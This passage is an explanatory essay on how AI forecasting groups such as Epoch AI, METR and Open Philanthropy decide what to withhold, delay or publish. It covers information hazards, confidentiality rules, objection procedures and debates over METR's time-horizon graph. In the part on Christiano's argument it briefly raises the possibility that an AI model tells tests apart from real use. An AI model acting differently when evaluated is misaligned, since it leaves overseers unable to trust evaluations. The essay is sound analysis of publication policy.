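# How AI forecasting and trend-research organizations decide what to publish

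## The organizations and their reasons for withholding information

AI forecasting organizations estimate how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and when it might reach particular abilities. Much of their work is trend research, which tracks the inputs and abilities of AI systems over time, using measures such as computing power, spending and test scores. Five organizations produce a large share of the public evidence: Epoch AI, AI Impacts, METR, the AI Futures Project, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. All of them publish a good deal, but each also withholds some of what it knows, delays it, makes it less precise, or shares it privately with a few readers.

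Organizations keep companies' unreleased models, donors' names and unpublished mathematics problems out of print for largely unrelated reasons. People in the field often explain such choices with the phrase "information hazard", but it fits fewer cases than its popularity suggests.

### The five organizations

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on machine-learning models. They founded an organization in April 2022, after the success of their paper that year on the computing power behind AI training. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists a first grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Epoch maintains databases of AI models, chips, data centers and investment, runs its own tests of new models, and built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the staff commit to publishing all their research by default. Epoch AI's *Our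 funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, far more than any other donor on the list has given. Epoch also does paid work. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, built benchmarks with OpenAI, and advised the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* describes its tracking of models and hardware as both a paid service and a public good. Epoch therefore holds test problems that outsiders should not see and commissioned work that clients may want to keep private.

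METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR's *Updates* give 2023 as its first full year of operation. In September 2023 the team announced that it would become a separate nonprofit, and in December it took its present name. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR also tests individual models before release and reviews companies' own risk reports. Donations fund nearly all of this work, and METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies. Of the five organizations, METR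 has the closest access to confidential company information. For instance, its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that AI agents had done significant engineering work inside AI companies, which would be hard to establish from outside.

Open Philanthropy is mainly a funder, but it also publishes research. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff wrote some of the most influential long reports on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system able to automate the hardest tasks people do. In 2023, Tom Davidson examined how long AI would need to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all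 of them. Open Philanthropy warned in its collection of these writings that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. It has given more than $4 billion since 2014, most closely in partnership with Good Ventures but increasingly with other donors, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its sensitive material is what applicants, grantees, donors and outside experts tell it in private.

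AI Impacts is a smaller project co-founded by Katja Grace, who remains its lead researcher. It describes its output as posts on particular questions, such as how much warning people would get before human-level AI, which the staff intend to revise as disagreements come up. That description doesn't include a founding year or funders. AI Impacts is also known for surveying machine-learning researchers about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. The individual responses are probably the most sensitive information it holds.

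Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project in October 2024. He had left OpenAI that April, worried that the company was putting product development ahead of safety. The group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, a quantitative timelines model that December, and a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" whom it does not name. It also runs tabletop exercises in which people from research and policy play out a scenario, and presumably some of what they say is not for quotation.

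| Organization | Main product | Most sensitive input |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Databases on AI models, chips and data centers; benchmarks | Unpublished test problems; work for clients |
| METR | Time horizons; evaluations of AI agents | Access to nonpublic models; company information |
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | Grants; staff reports on AI timelines | Private disclosures by grantees, donors and experts |
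| AI Impacts | Reference posts; surveys of AI researchers | Individual survey answers |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios; a timelines model | Private remarks by exercise participants and other contacts |

METR states what it considers most sensitive. For the other four organizations, the last column is inferred from the kind of work they do.

The five are also closely connected. Coefficient Giving is Epoch's largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Epoch and the AI Futures Project, and its recommendations have led to funding for METR. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark. Cotra now works at METR, and Kokotajlo used to contribute to AI Impacts. These ties make it easy for colleagues at different organizations to share unpublished results. They also mean that when one of these organizations vouches for another, its endorsement is not fully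 independent.

### Information hazards in forecasts and trend data

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, though they do damage too. A forecast fits it awkwardly, since nobody can yet call a probability for 2030 true or false, but the evidence behind the forecast can be an information hazard in the strict sense.

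Three of Bostrom's hazard types summarized in *Types of information hazards* apply to trend research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a detailed account of how one company got more performance out of the same chips. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. The claim that models improve predictably as developers add computing power might qualify. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to something that people could already have known. Most trend research, if it is hazardous at all, belongs in this last category, because much of it assembles public facts into a chart that is hard to ignore.

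Some people fear that such a chart will persuade a company, an investor or a government to spend more on AI, leaving less time to make it safe. A reader raised this concern when Epoch launched, noting that *The Economist* had shown Epoch's work under the words "The blessings of scale". The reader asked how the team decided what to communicate, given that excitement about scaling could be counterproductive. Someone replied that major companies already had huge incentives to invest and would hardly need encouragement.

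That reply depends on what Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, calls "counterfactual rarity" in its guide to the literature on information hazards. The guide starts with potency, meaning how many people the information could affect, how badly, and for how long. It recommends publishing information of low potency. If potency is high, the next step is to consider how many others already have the information or soon will. If many do, withholding it achieves little, and effort should go into controlling how people use it. Only information that is both potent and rare is a good candidate for secrecy. A growth rate that Epoch works out from public documents scores low on rarity for the leading AI companies, which know their own spending better than Epoch does, but higher for a finance ministry that has never looked at the subject. Nonlinear also cautions against assuming that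 technically available facts are widely known in practice.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a formal model to examine whether openness about AI capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Developers in the model can cut corners on safety to win, and the paper compares three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, each developer knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Disclosure leads developers to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to take more risks if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Full disclosure is the most dangerous of the three only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it is more dangerous for each developer to know only its own capability than for everyone to know everyone's.

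So the model is not a general argument for secrecy, and people who disagree about how decisive the real race is will draw opposite conclusions from it. It also applies more directly to METR's measurements of particular companies' AI models than to Epoch's industry-wide trends, because the information in the model is about where rivals stand.

### Five reasons for withholding

Fear of speeding up AI development has had some effect on what Epoch publishes. A staff member has recalled at least three occasions when the team dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. The staff member did not name the topics, so it is an inference that the team was worried about acceleration each time.

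Organizations also withhold information that would expose a third party or lose the organization a source. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), each of its funds now has its own page, which lists only the contributing donors who agree to be named. Publishing the other names could harm identifiable people. Donors, survey respondents and engineers who share information may also stop cooperating if they unexpectedly appear in print.

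Organizations must also withhold information they received in confidence, even when publishing it would hurt no one, because they promised to. METR's arrangements are the most elaborate on record. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. When a company gives METR access to a model it has not released or announced, staff assign the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and use that name even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output. The policy also covers less obvious leaks. Staff give information away by exclusion when they confirm that they do *not* have access to a model, and they might also reveal something by betting on a public prediction market about a subject on which they have inside knowledge.

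These rules also affect forecasting. METR asks its staff not to make sweeping remarks, such as that every company's models are still far from managing a certain task, unless they are speaking officially for METR. They may still discuss specific points that public information supports. Forecasters would very much like to hear the broader assessments, but the people best placed to give them have agreed not to do so unofficially.

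Readers are also likely to misunderstand some results. METR ran a randomized controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own repositories with and without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed that AI was making them faster. A headline could easily reduce this to "AI makes programmers slower." METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) cautions that the finding is a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. METR published the result, but the risk of misreading affected how it presented the number.

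The last reason is to keep benchmarks valid. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public online, developers may include them in the next model's training data, accidentally or deliberately. A high score then partly reflects the model's exposure to the answers. For this reason, Epoch publishes FrontierMath scores but keeps most of the problems private.

Of these five reasons, only the fear of acceleration involves an information hazard in the sense that people in AI usually debate, which is true knowledge about AI that makes the world as a whole more dangerous. Bostrom's broader definition also covers exposing a donor, since the information is true and someone suffers, but deciding whether to name a donor doesn't require a theory of AI races. A misread result does harm by leading people to believe something false. A leaked test question makes the test unreliable, so the public ends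 up knowing less about AI.

The remedy depends on the reason for withholding. If a finding might accelerate AI development, an organization can hold it back, delay it, or show it only to a few people who can use it well. If a finding might expose someone, rounding a figure or removing a name is often enough to protect them, and it leaves the trend intact. An organization with confidential material can ask the owner for permission to publish, and if the material concerns an unreleased model, much of the problem disappears when the company announces it. When readers might misread a surprising result, the organization can publish the exact result with its conditions, since a vague version invites worse guesses. An organization that runs a test must keep the questions strictly secret but can publish the method and scores.

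An organization that says only "information hazard" therefore hasn't told readers enough to judge whether the remedy suits the problem. Organizations also publish less for reasons unrelated to preventing harm. Open Philanthropy once published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving attributes the cutback to growth, saying that this kind of radical transparency "didn't scale well". In the same announcement, it replaced its central database of grants with separate selections of featured grants for each fund. Outsiders have less to read, much as if the organization had deliberately withheld information, but the explanation is staff time.

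### Four questions to ask of any practice

Good intentions are hard to assess from outside, so it helps to ask the same questions about every practice: whether there is a written rule, who decides, whether anyone records the exceptions, and whether an outsider can check.

METR's handling of confidential information does fairly well on these. METR has a written policy and has published a description of it with excerpts, though the description does not identify who assigns a piece of information to one of the six levels. Staff keep an internal log of slips and near-misses and review them afterwards. In August 2026 METR also published an account of two security incidents, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models. Outside experts comment on METR's security, and it holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an independent auditor examines the design of an organization's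 controls. These measures check how well METR protects its secrets, but not whether it is keeping the right things secret.

Epoch AI's commitments are about publication itself, and they are harder to audit. Its rule is to publish by default, with exceptions such as consulting for governments on sensitive topics. It pledges to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but reserves the right to leave engagements under $30,000 off its public list "for simplicity". Outsiders can compare that list with what clients announce, but they can't count the articles Epoch decided not to write. Nonlinear describes the same problem in research on the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. Successful attempts are missing from the statistics because only the failures become well known.

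## Internal review: who can stop a publication

Of the five organizations, only Epoch appears to have publicly described how its staff can stop a publication because it might do harm. It did so in four short points in a comment thread, during the week it introduced itself.

### Epoch's objection procedure

Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing Epoch*, presented the new organization on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 27, 2022. When a reader asked how the team chose what to communicate, Jaime Sevilla, one of the seven founders and later Epoch's director, replied on June 29 with what he called the current publication policy:

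1. When Epoch announces that it intends to publish a paper or blog post, any staff member can object.
2. Staff then discuss the objection. If they conclude that the work would do harm, and that the harm outweighs the benefits, Epoch does not publish.
3. If they reach no consensus, they take the question to some "trusted partners" and ask for advice.
4. Epoch shares some of the unpublished work privately, case by case.

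An objection under this rule starts a discussion but doesn't block publication by itself. This is sensible because if every objection were a veto, the most worried person on the team would decide most cases, and the organization would publish less as it grew. If each of the seven founders independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a given post, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. In a team of thirty, it would be about 96%. The true figures would be lower because colleagues read the same arguments and talk to each other, but the chance of an objection would still rise with team size.

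Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often anyone had objected and what had resulted. On July 1 Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular Epoch products, none of which led to a substantive change. But he could also think of at least three cases of the dropped projects and trimmed articles mentioned earlier. He thought the team was good at noticing early when something might be controversial or when a less conspicuous framing was available.

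Sevilla was working from memory, and he did not say what period these figures covered or how many publications there were in total. Epoch had existed for only a few months. Still, the formal discussions changed nothing of substance, while informal judgments changed at least three pieces of work, probably before anyone had announced an intention to publish. Stein-Perlman had been surprised that the policy focused on intervening after someone had written a piece, and on refusing to publish it when an edit might be enough. Sevilla agreed, and said he expected most of these discussions to lead to edits.

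The two also disagreed briefly about whether outsiders should ask such questions. Sevilla said he had strongly downvoted Stein-Perlman to discourage more conversation on the topic. He also thought it was bad policy to ask organizations about secret projects, since any that had them might have to lie. He then decided he was overthinking it and withdrew the downvotes. His worry has some basis, because an organization that answers "none" for three years and then declines to answer reveals that something has changed. Epoch could avoid most of that problem by publishing a yearly count of objections and dropped projects without naming the topics, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

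Sevilla also didn't say who decides if staff still disagree after the partners have given their advice. It could be the director, a majority, or the author of the piece, and the result could depend on which. He didn't say either whether Epoch publishes or waits in the meantime.

He did not name the trusted partners either. The announcement lists two close collaborators, Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, a research organization that was also Epoch's fiscal sponsor (its legal and financial host). It also lists two advisers, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson of MIT. Epoch would probably have turned to some of these people. If so, employees of Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, may have had a say in whether a piece was published. Readers would want to know that, even if those employees were the best-informed people available.

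### Later policy at Epoch, and the other organizations

It is unclear whether Epoch AI still uses the 2022 procedure. Epoch lists publishing all its research by default among its commitments, but mentions no objection step there. *Support us* lists six questions that staff ask before they take on a partner: whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the project will deepen their understanding, whether the work will be public, whether Epoch will keep full editorial independence, whether they can learn from the partner, and whether the price is good. None of these questions is about whether publication could do harm.

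On the same page, Epoch AI calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and its staff are split on the question. It acknowledges that some of its projects speed up AI development and others slow it down, and says it chooses them because their primary purpose is public understanding. In 2022, Sevilla gave a different test, under which staff would stop a publication if its harm outweighed its benefits. An organization with no position on whether faster AI is harmful will struggle to count acceleration as either a harm or a benefit.

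Sevilla later described how this works in practice in a forum comment, writing as director but from a personal perspective. He said Epoch was willing to publish work that plausibly speeds up AI development if it served the mission, and gave two examples: the FrontierMath benchmark and a paper on distributed training, which means training one model across several sites. He also said that Epoch's management had chosen not to talk about AI risk publicly or work publicly on measuring it. The managers disagreed about the risk, thought discussing it would alienate skeptical stakeholders, and found the evidence too weak to write about comfortably. He warned that other managers might not endorse his account.

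So in at least one case, management kept a whole subject out of Epoch's public work. Employees can object to a paper before it is published, but in this case there was no paper. Funders seem to have had less of this power. Sevilla wrote that Epoch had complete editorial control, and that he had turned down topic suggestions from Open Philanthropy staff when they didn't match his plans.

The effect of an objection rule also depends on the staff's views. Sevilla said that he had become more skeptical of AI risk over the previous two years and that his staff ranged from very worried to skeptical. Three employees, including co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. People with that aim are unlikely to object to an article because it might accelerate AI. A team that includes both them and very worried colleagues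 will often fail to reach consensus, and Sevilla named no final decision-maker for that situation.

AI Impacts, Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project do not appear to have published rules on who can object to or stop a publication, though they may well have internal ones. METR has published confidentiality levels to protect what companies entrust to it, but does not seem to have published an equivalent for its own findings that might do harm.

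Conjecture, an AI safety company, set much firmer rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy names a coordinator and a line of succession, and it requires every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before anyone makes private information public. Conjecture also expects staff to admit, if someone asks directly, that they are withholding things under a policy, which was not Sevilla's first instinct. However, Conjecture wrote these rules for techniques that could speed up AI training, and they would be excessive for most trend research.

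### Christiano's case for sharing

Sevilla's policy calls for weighing harm against benefit, but he gave no method for doing so. A year later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a detailed attempt to weigh the two for measurements of what AI systems can do. He had helped incubate ARC Evals, the team that became METR, and the team asked him to lay out his views.

Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing such information significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may draw more investment into the field. He included test tasks, results, discussions of what particular systems do well and badly, and even small design improvements where these are hard to separate from the results. Much of this material concerned language model agents, which carry out a task as a series of steps, with a language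 model doing each one.

When ARC Evals published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude that August, it left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had tested, and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more of this material. He believed his colleagues broadly sympathized but wanted a wider debate first.

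Christiano argued that better understanding would help because developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions. They may spend too little on security, because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do. Even careful developers can go wrong if they assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react largely to evidence of dangerous abilities, and unless there is a dramatic accident, that evidence has to come from measurement. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

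On the other side is acceleration. If people have been underestimating AI, correcting them may lead them to invest more, and better tests may help researchers make faster progress. Christiano gave several reasons to think the effect is modest:

- The people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing hard enough to run into diminishing returns.
- Those who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them, so published results mostly inform outsiders.
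- Useful ideas tend to surface anyway. Several people independently found that GPT-3 did better when it wrote out its reasoning, all within two months of its release.

Christiano put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the costs and called this a wild guess. If sharing cut the risk by 20%, for example, acceleration would add back between 2% and 4%. His conclusion would be overturned only if the ratio were wrong by a factor of at least five, which is possible when both quantities are guesses.

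Christiano thought the harm would be small partly because a speed-up now may be partly offset by slower progress later. If developers make the easy improvements today, fewer will be left when investment rises. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems themselves.

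If *r* is the number of days that come back and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net result of a one-day speed-up, measured in present days, is

net = *r* × *v* − 1

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 the result is exactly zero, so the trade breaks even. The table gives the result for other values.

| Days returned later (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
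|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

In the middle column, which Christiano used, the result switches between a net loss and a net gain at his central guess. Across his range, it runs from a loss of a full day to a gain of four-fifths of a day. The right-hand column is relevant because he thought a later day might be worth much more than double, especially for policy. He considered a day of policy work in 2023 far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several further doublings. If a later day is worth no more than a day now, the trade is a net loss at every point in his range.

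The 5-to-10 ratio doesn't come from this calculation. If the trade really broke even, acceleration would do no net harm and the ratio would be infinite. Christiano was unsure whether extra investment was good or bad, but on balance he thought it harmful, though much less so than many people feared. A reader who rejects the half-day guess can still favor publication if the benefits of understanding are large enough.

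A footnote by Christiano makes the half-day figure hard to reuse in 2026. He pointed out that *r* can be negative, meaning that a speed-up now leads to a further speed-up later. Averaged over all kinds of progress, *r* must be zero, because accelerating everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. It is positive in areas with little investment and negative in areas with heavy investment. His figure for agents assumed that they were a neglected area, with companies spending billions on the underlying models and perhaps only millions on agents. Judging by METR's report of agents' engineering work inside AI companies, that has changed. By Christiano's reasoning, the returned time has probably shrunk and may have gone negative. If so, a higher value of later time, *v*, increases the loss. At *r* = −0.25, a one-day speed-up loses the equivalent of 1.5 days if *v* = 2, and 2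 days if *v* = 4.

Christiano also addressed who should be able to stop a release, writing that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus estimate of a risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and said he would become more skeptical if a relevant community turned out to be mostly opposed. But he denied that silence was a safe default, since limiting public understanding of AI could easily have catastrophic consequences. On that view, an organization that can't reach consensus can't assume that withholding its work is safe.

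### Why METR publishes time horizons

In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, METR researcher David Rein explained that ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, so people tracking progress over many years had to compare different tests by intuition. The time horizon puts models' performance on a single scale, using tasks that take from a few seconds to about ten hours. METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research because the catastrophes it worries about most depend on those skills. Rein accepted that it is basically legitimate to object that this focus overstates what AI can do in other fields.

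He also wanted an intuitive number that people could connect directly with real work. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member similarly calls human task time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

When a measure is easy to understand, people who want AI to progress faster can understand it too. One forum user raised this concern with METR. The user wrote that the time horizon helped with thinking about timelines, but was close to the last benchmark AI companies should be trying to improve, because it rewards acting independently for long periods on tasks relevant to building better AI. The user asked whether METR had said anything about this.

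A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that drawing attention to such a number during a period of massive hype was bound to create some hype, but that the project was still highly positive overall. The employee said AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and were explicitly aiming for it, but the public didn't know that it might be technically feasible within a few years. In the employee's view, METR's job was to tell people what the companies believed and to help policymakers and others act on it.

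The employee also described what the world would look like if the main effect had been to attract investment in self-improving AI. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic. Business customers would be choosing models by time horizon. Company roadmaps, leaked or public, would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The employee saw no such signs. This is better than asserting that the harm is small, because any of these signs could have appeared. But they are all signs of influence on AI companies and their customers, and investors could respond to the graph without producing any of them.

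Another commenter, apparently from inside an AI company, agreed that people exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks. The commenter argued that a company gains little from a good score when it has hundreds of millions of users who have never heard of most tests. The commenter wrote that the company did care about long tasks and about automating AI research, but not because of METR's benchmark.

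METR did take some precautions. According to the employee, the team chose not to color the models on its graph by company, discussed risks in several parts of the original paper, published no leaderboard, and kept many tasks private, though the last was mainly to protect the benchmark. It also added caveats and follow-up studies. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists notes on the measure's limitations, research on how the software around a model affects its score, and a correction of a modeling error. The employee had considered stronger measures, such as releasing numbers less often, seeking less publicity, or making a worse benchmark. None was appealing at the time, though that might change. As at Epoch in 2022, concern about acceleration seems to have affected how METR presented the work more than whether it released it.

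### The objection that measurement is no longer enough

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, a June 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks and is now less proud of that, examines who uses METR's time horizon graph. *The New York Times* reported that both optimists and worriers had seized on it. *The Atlantic* used it in an article on whether AI is a bubble. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on, and extended METR's trend to a point in 2037 when agents could do a century of expert work. The writer concludes that the graph is currently more useful to AI companies and investors than to the general public, many of whom use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do.

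The essay infers that the graph probably increased venture funding, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) had already raised the same suspicion, based on anecdotes. The Sequoia article shows that the graph impressed investors, but not that it led them to invest more, and Sequoia had plenty of other reasons to like AI agents. The essay also concedes that its list is neither comprehensive nor unbiased. Its best counterargument is that governments learn from the graph too, and may use it better than companies do.

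A second argument concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve. The essay suggests that the time horizon is becoming a target in the same way, even if no company trains on METR's tasks. The METR employee had anticipated the comparison and thought it weak. Chip makers could plan for the next generation of chips, which is probably how Moore's law sped up progress, but planning for the next time horizon is much harder.

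A reader replying to a reposted copy of the essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* pointed out that METR published the graph on March 19, 2025, too late to affect the models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a good argument against the idea that the graph created the original trend, but the essay is mostly about investment since then. The reader also compared the trend to a law of physics that doesn't depend on anyone's will, which goes too far. Performance may rise predictably with computing power, but people still decide how much computing power to buy, and a persuasive graph can affect that decision.

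The reply is more convincing on the usefulness of the measurements. The essay argues instead for work that takes a position on how AI development should go, such as testing whether people can monitor what a model is doing. The reader noted that METR had taken roughly this kind of position when it extrapolated the time-horizon trend for GPT-5.1 and judged that six more months of development would pose low risk on the threats it was considering. If METR stopped measuring time horizons, it would lose part of its basis for such judgments.

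The essay proposes that METR and similar organizations spend more of their effort on other kinds of work. It doesn't propose that METR keep its results secret. A review like Epoch's, in which staff object once a paper is nearly ready, comes too late to redirect that effort because the organization has already spent it.

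## Circulating drafts and delaying publication

An organization that wants to release work it isn't ready to stand behind can circulate a draft or wait. Circulating a draft gets the authors criticism while they can still use it, but readers see numbers that may change. Staff who wait can check the numbers before readers see them. Outsiders often can't tell whether staff are waiting because they fear that publishing would cause harm, because they are still fixing mistakes, or because nobody has time to finish. There is little sign that fear of harm played a part in three well-known cases, at Open Philanthropy, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts.

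### Ajeya Cotra's draft report

Cotra's report on AI timelines has been a draft since September 2020, when she posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, linked to a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. She wanted feedback but asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as "just posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter".

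Cotra explained that she had written most of the report before July and hadn't yet worked in all the feedback she had received since. She had concentrated on the structure of the argument, so many of the numbers were still changing, and there might be errors. The conclusions also didn't represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" yet. She was worried about quality and about readers attributing one employee's provisional numbers to a large funder, not about dangerous information.

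Her request makes more sense in light of how the model works. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, interviewed her in May 2021, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She then estimated when a developer could afford to train such a system, in four steps:

1. Estimate the computing power of the human brain. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second.
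2. Adjust for the difference between brains and machines. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, but a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does. On balance she assumed a model ten times larger than the brain, if someone had to build it in 2020.
3. Use trends in training costs to estimate the total computation needed to train a model of that size. Three versions of this step gave answers from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Other methods in the report extended the range on both sides, to about 22 orders of magnitude overall.
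4. Work out when that much computation becomes affordable.

If the computation a developer can afford grew tenfold every three years, the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ would amount to 21 years. Someone who sees only a curve on Twitter, or a single median year, can't tell which assumptions produced it. The date when developers could afford the computation was also only a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra told Filan that it might come sooner if developers combined several specialized models, or later if they lacked suitable data. She thought people should still be very uncertain after reading the report.

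Waiting for a finished version would also have delayed outside checks on the reasoning behind a conclusion that Open Philanthropy was already roughly acting on. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization, had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and staff were provisionally working on that basis. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether there was a good case for a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. A convincing case would justify spending more on AI risk and making more specific bets about which institutions and methods would matter. If Cotra had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, she thought the organization would have moved toward slower work, such as reaching high school students.

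She also told Filan that a good case would help persuade people to work on the problem. This goal is somewhat at odds with her request, because people tend to quote persuasive documents.

### How the draft spread

By July 2026, more than 150 posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had linked to Cotra's post. A forecasting newsletter linked to it on October 1, 2020, and the Alignment Newsletter covered the report two weeks later. Many of the later links were in long critiques, replies and explanations, which is the kind of sharing she had wanted.

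But shorter versions spread as well. In August 2021 Karnofsky published a summary of the method "in a nutshell". He explained the reasoning at some length, but he also reduced the result to three numbers: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Once the head of the organization had published such a short version, it was hard to expect others not to. A year later Cotra posted an update on her personal timelines, and within a day someone had published a forum post titled "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040". This low-bandwidth summary gave only two dates, though it described her own view and not the original model.

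One LessWrong reviewer called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared it to the models that climate scientists use. But the reviewer objected to people averaging the date from her model with a date from a different method, and wanted them to keep her framework and change the inputs instead. For example, someone who thinks that data will hold AI back more than computing power can raise the estimated training requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. Rerunning the model takes much more effort than averaging two dates, but Cotra had made it fairly easy. She published the model's code, and the research organization Ought connected it to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could see other people's estimates for the parameters.

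The report does not appear to have a final version. Cotra published her 2022 update as a separate post, and people were still arguing over the original method in 2026. She had cautioned that the conclusions did not "yet" represent an institutional view, which suggested that one might follow, but Open Philanthropy later said that it had no institutional view on AI.

The draft label let Cotra be candid about weak inputs and let critics reach her before she had committed to them. It also gave Open Philanthropy some deniability, since the organization could describe a bad estimate as one employee's unfinished work. That is reasonable if the organization hasn't adopted the estimate, but less so if it uses the estimate to decide what to fund.

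However, a writer cannot take back a draft once it is public. Cotra could edit the files in her folder, but not the newsletters and summaries that had already quoted them. Her request appeared at the top of one page, so people who saw the numbers elsewhere never read it. A permanent draft also leaves it unclear when the writer has to answer criticism. Readers expect known errors in a finished report to be corrected, but someone who has only released a draft can always say that a revision is coming.

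### Open Philanthropy's openness policy and published reviews

Karnofsky had explained in September 2016 how Open Philanthropy was rethinking openness. Write-ups took staff time and could cause trouble for the people they discussed. He still wanted to share what would help others learn, but he no longer thought the organization should try to make all its reasoning public. Cotra's draft is consistent with that policy. It gave outsiders a detailed argument they could use, and the organization avoided the work of agreeing on an official position.

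Open Philanthropy also published outside reviews of some of its other AI reports. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI and Tom Davidson's on explosive economic growth both have public reviews, some of them quite critical. Readers can learn from these reviews whether experts found a report convincing, which makes them much more useful than a list of names in the acknowledgments, which shows only that the experts saw a draft.

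Cotra's report also got public reviews, but only after the draft had been circulating for two years. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, posted his thoughts on it in September 2022, and a link to an external review by Jennifer Lin appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum that November. The reviews could help a careful reader, but Cotra had no final version in which to answer them, and many people had presumably formed their opinions long before.

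### AI 2027

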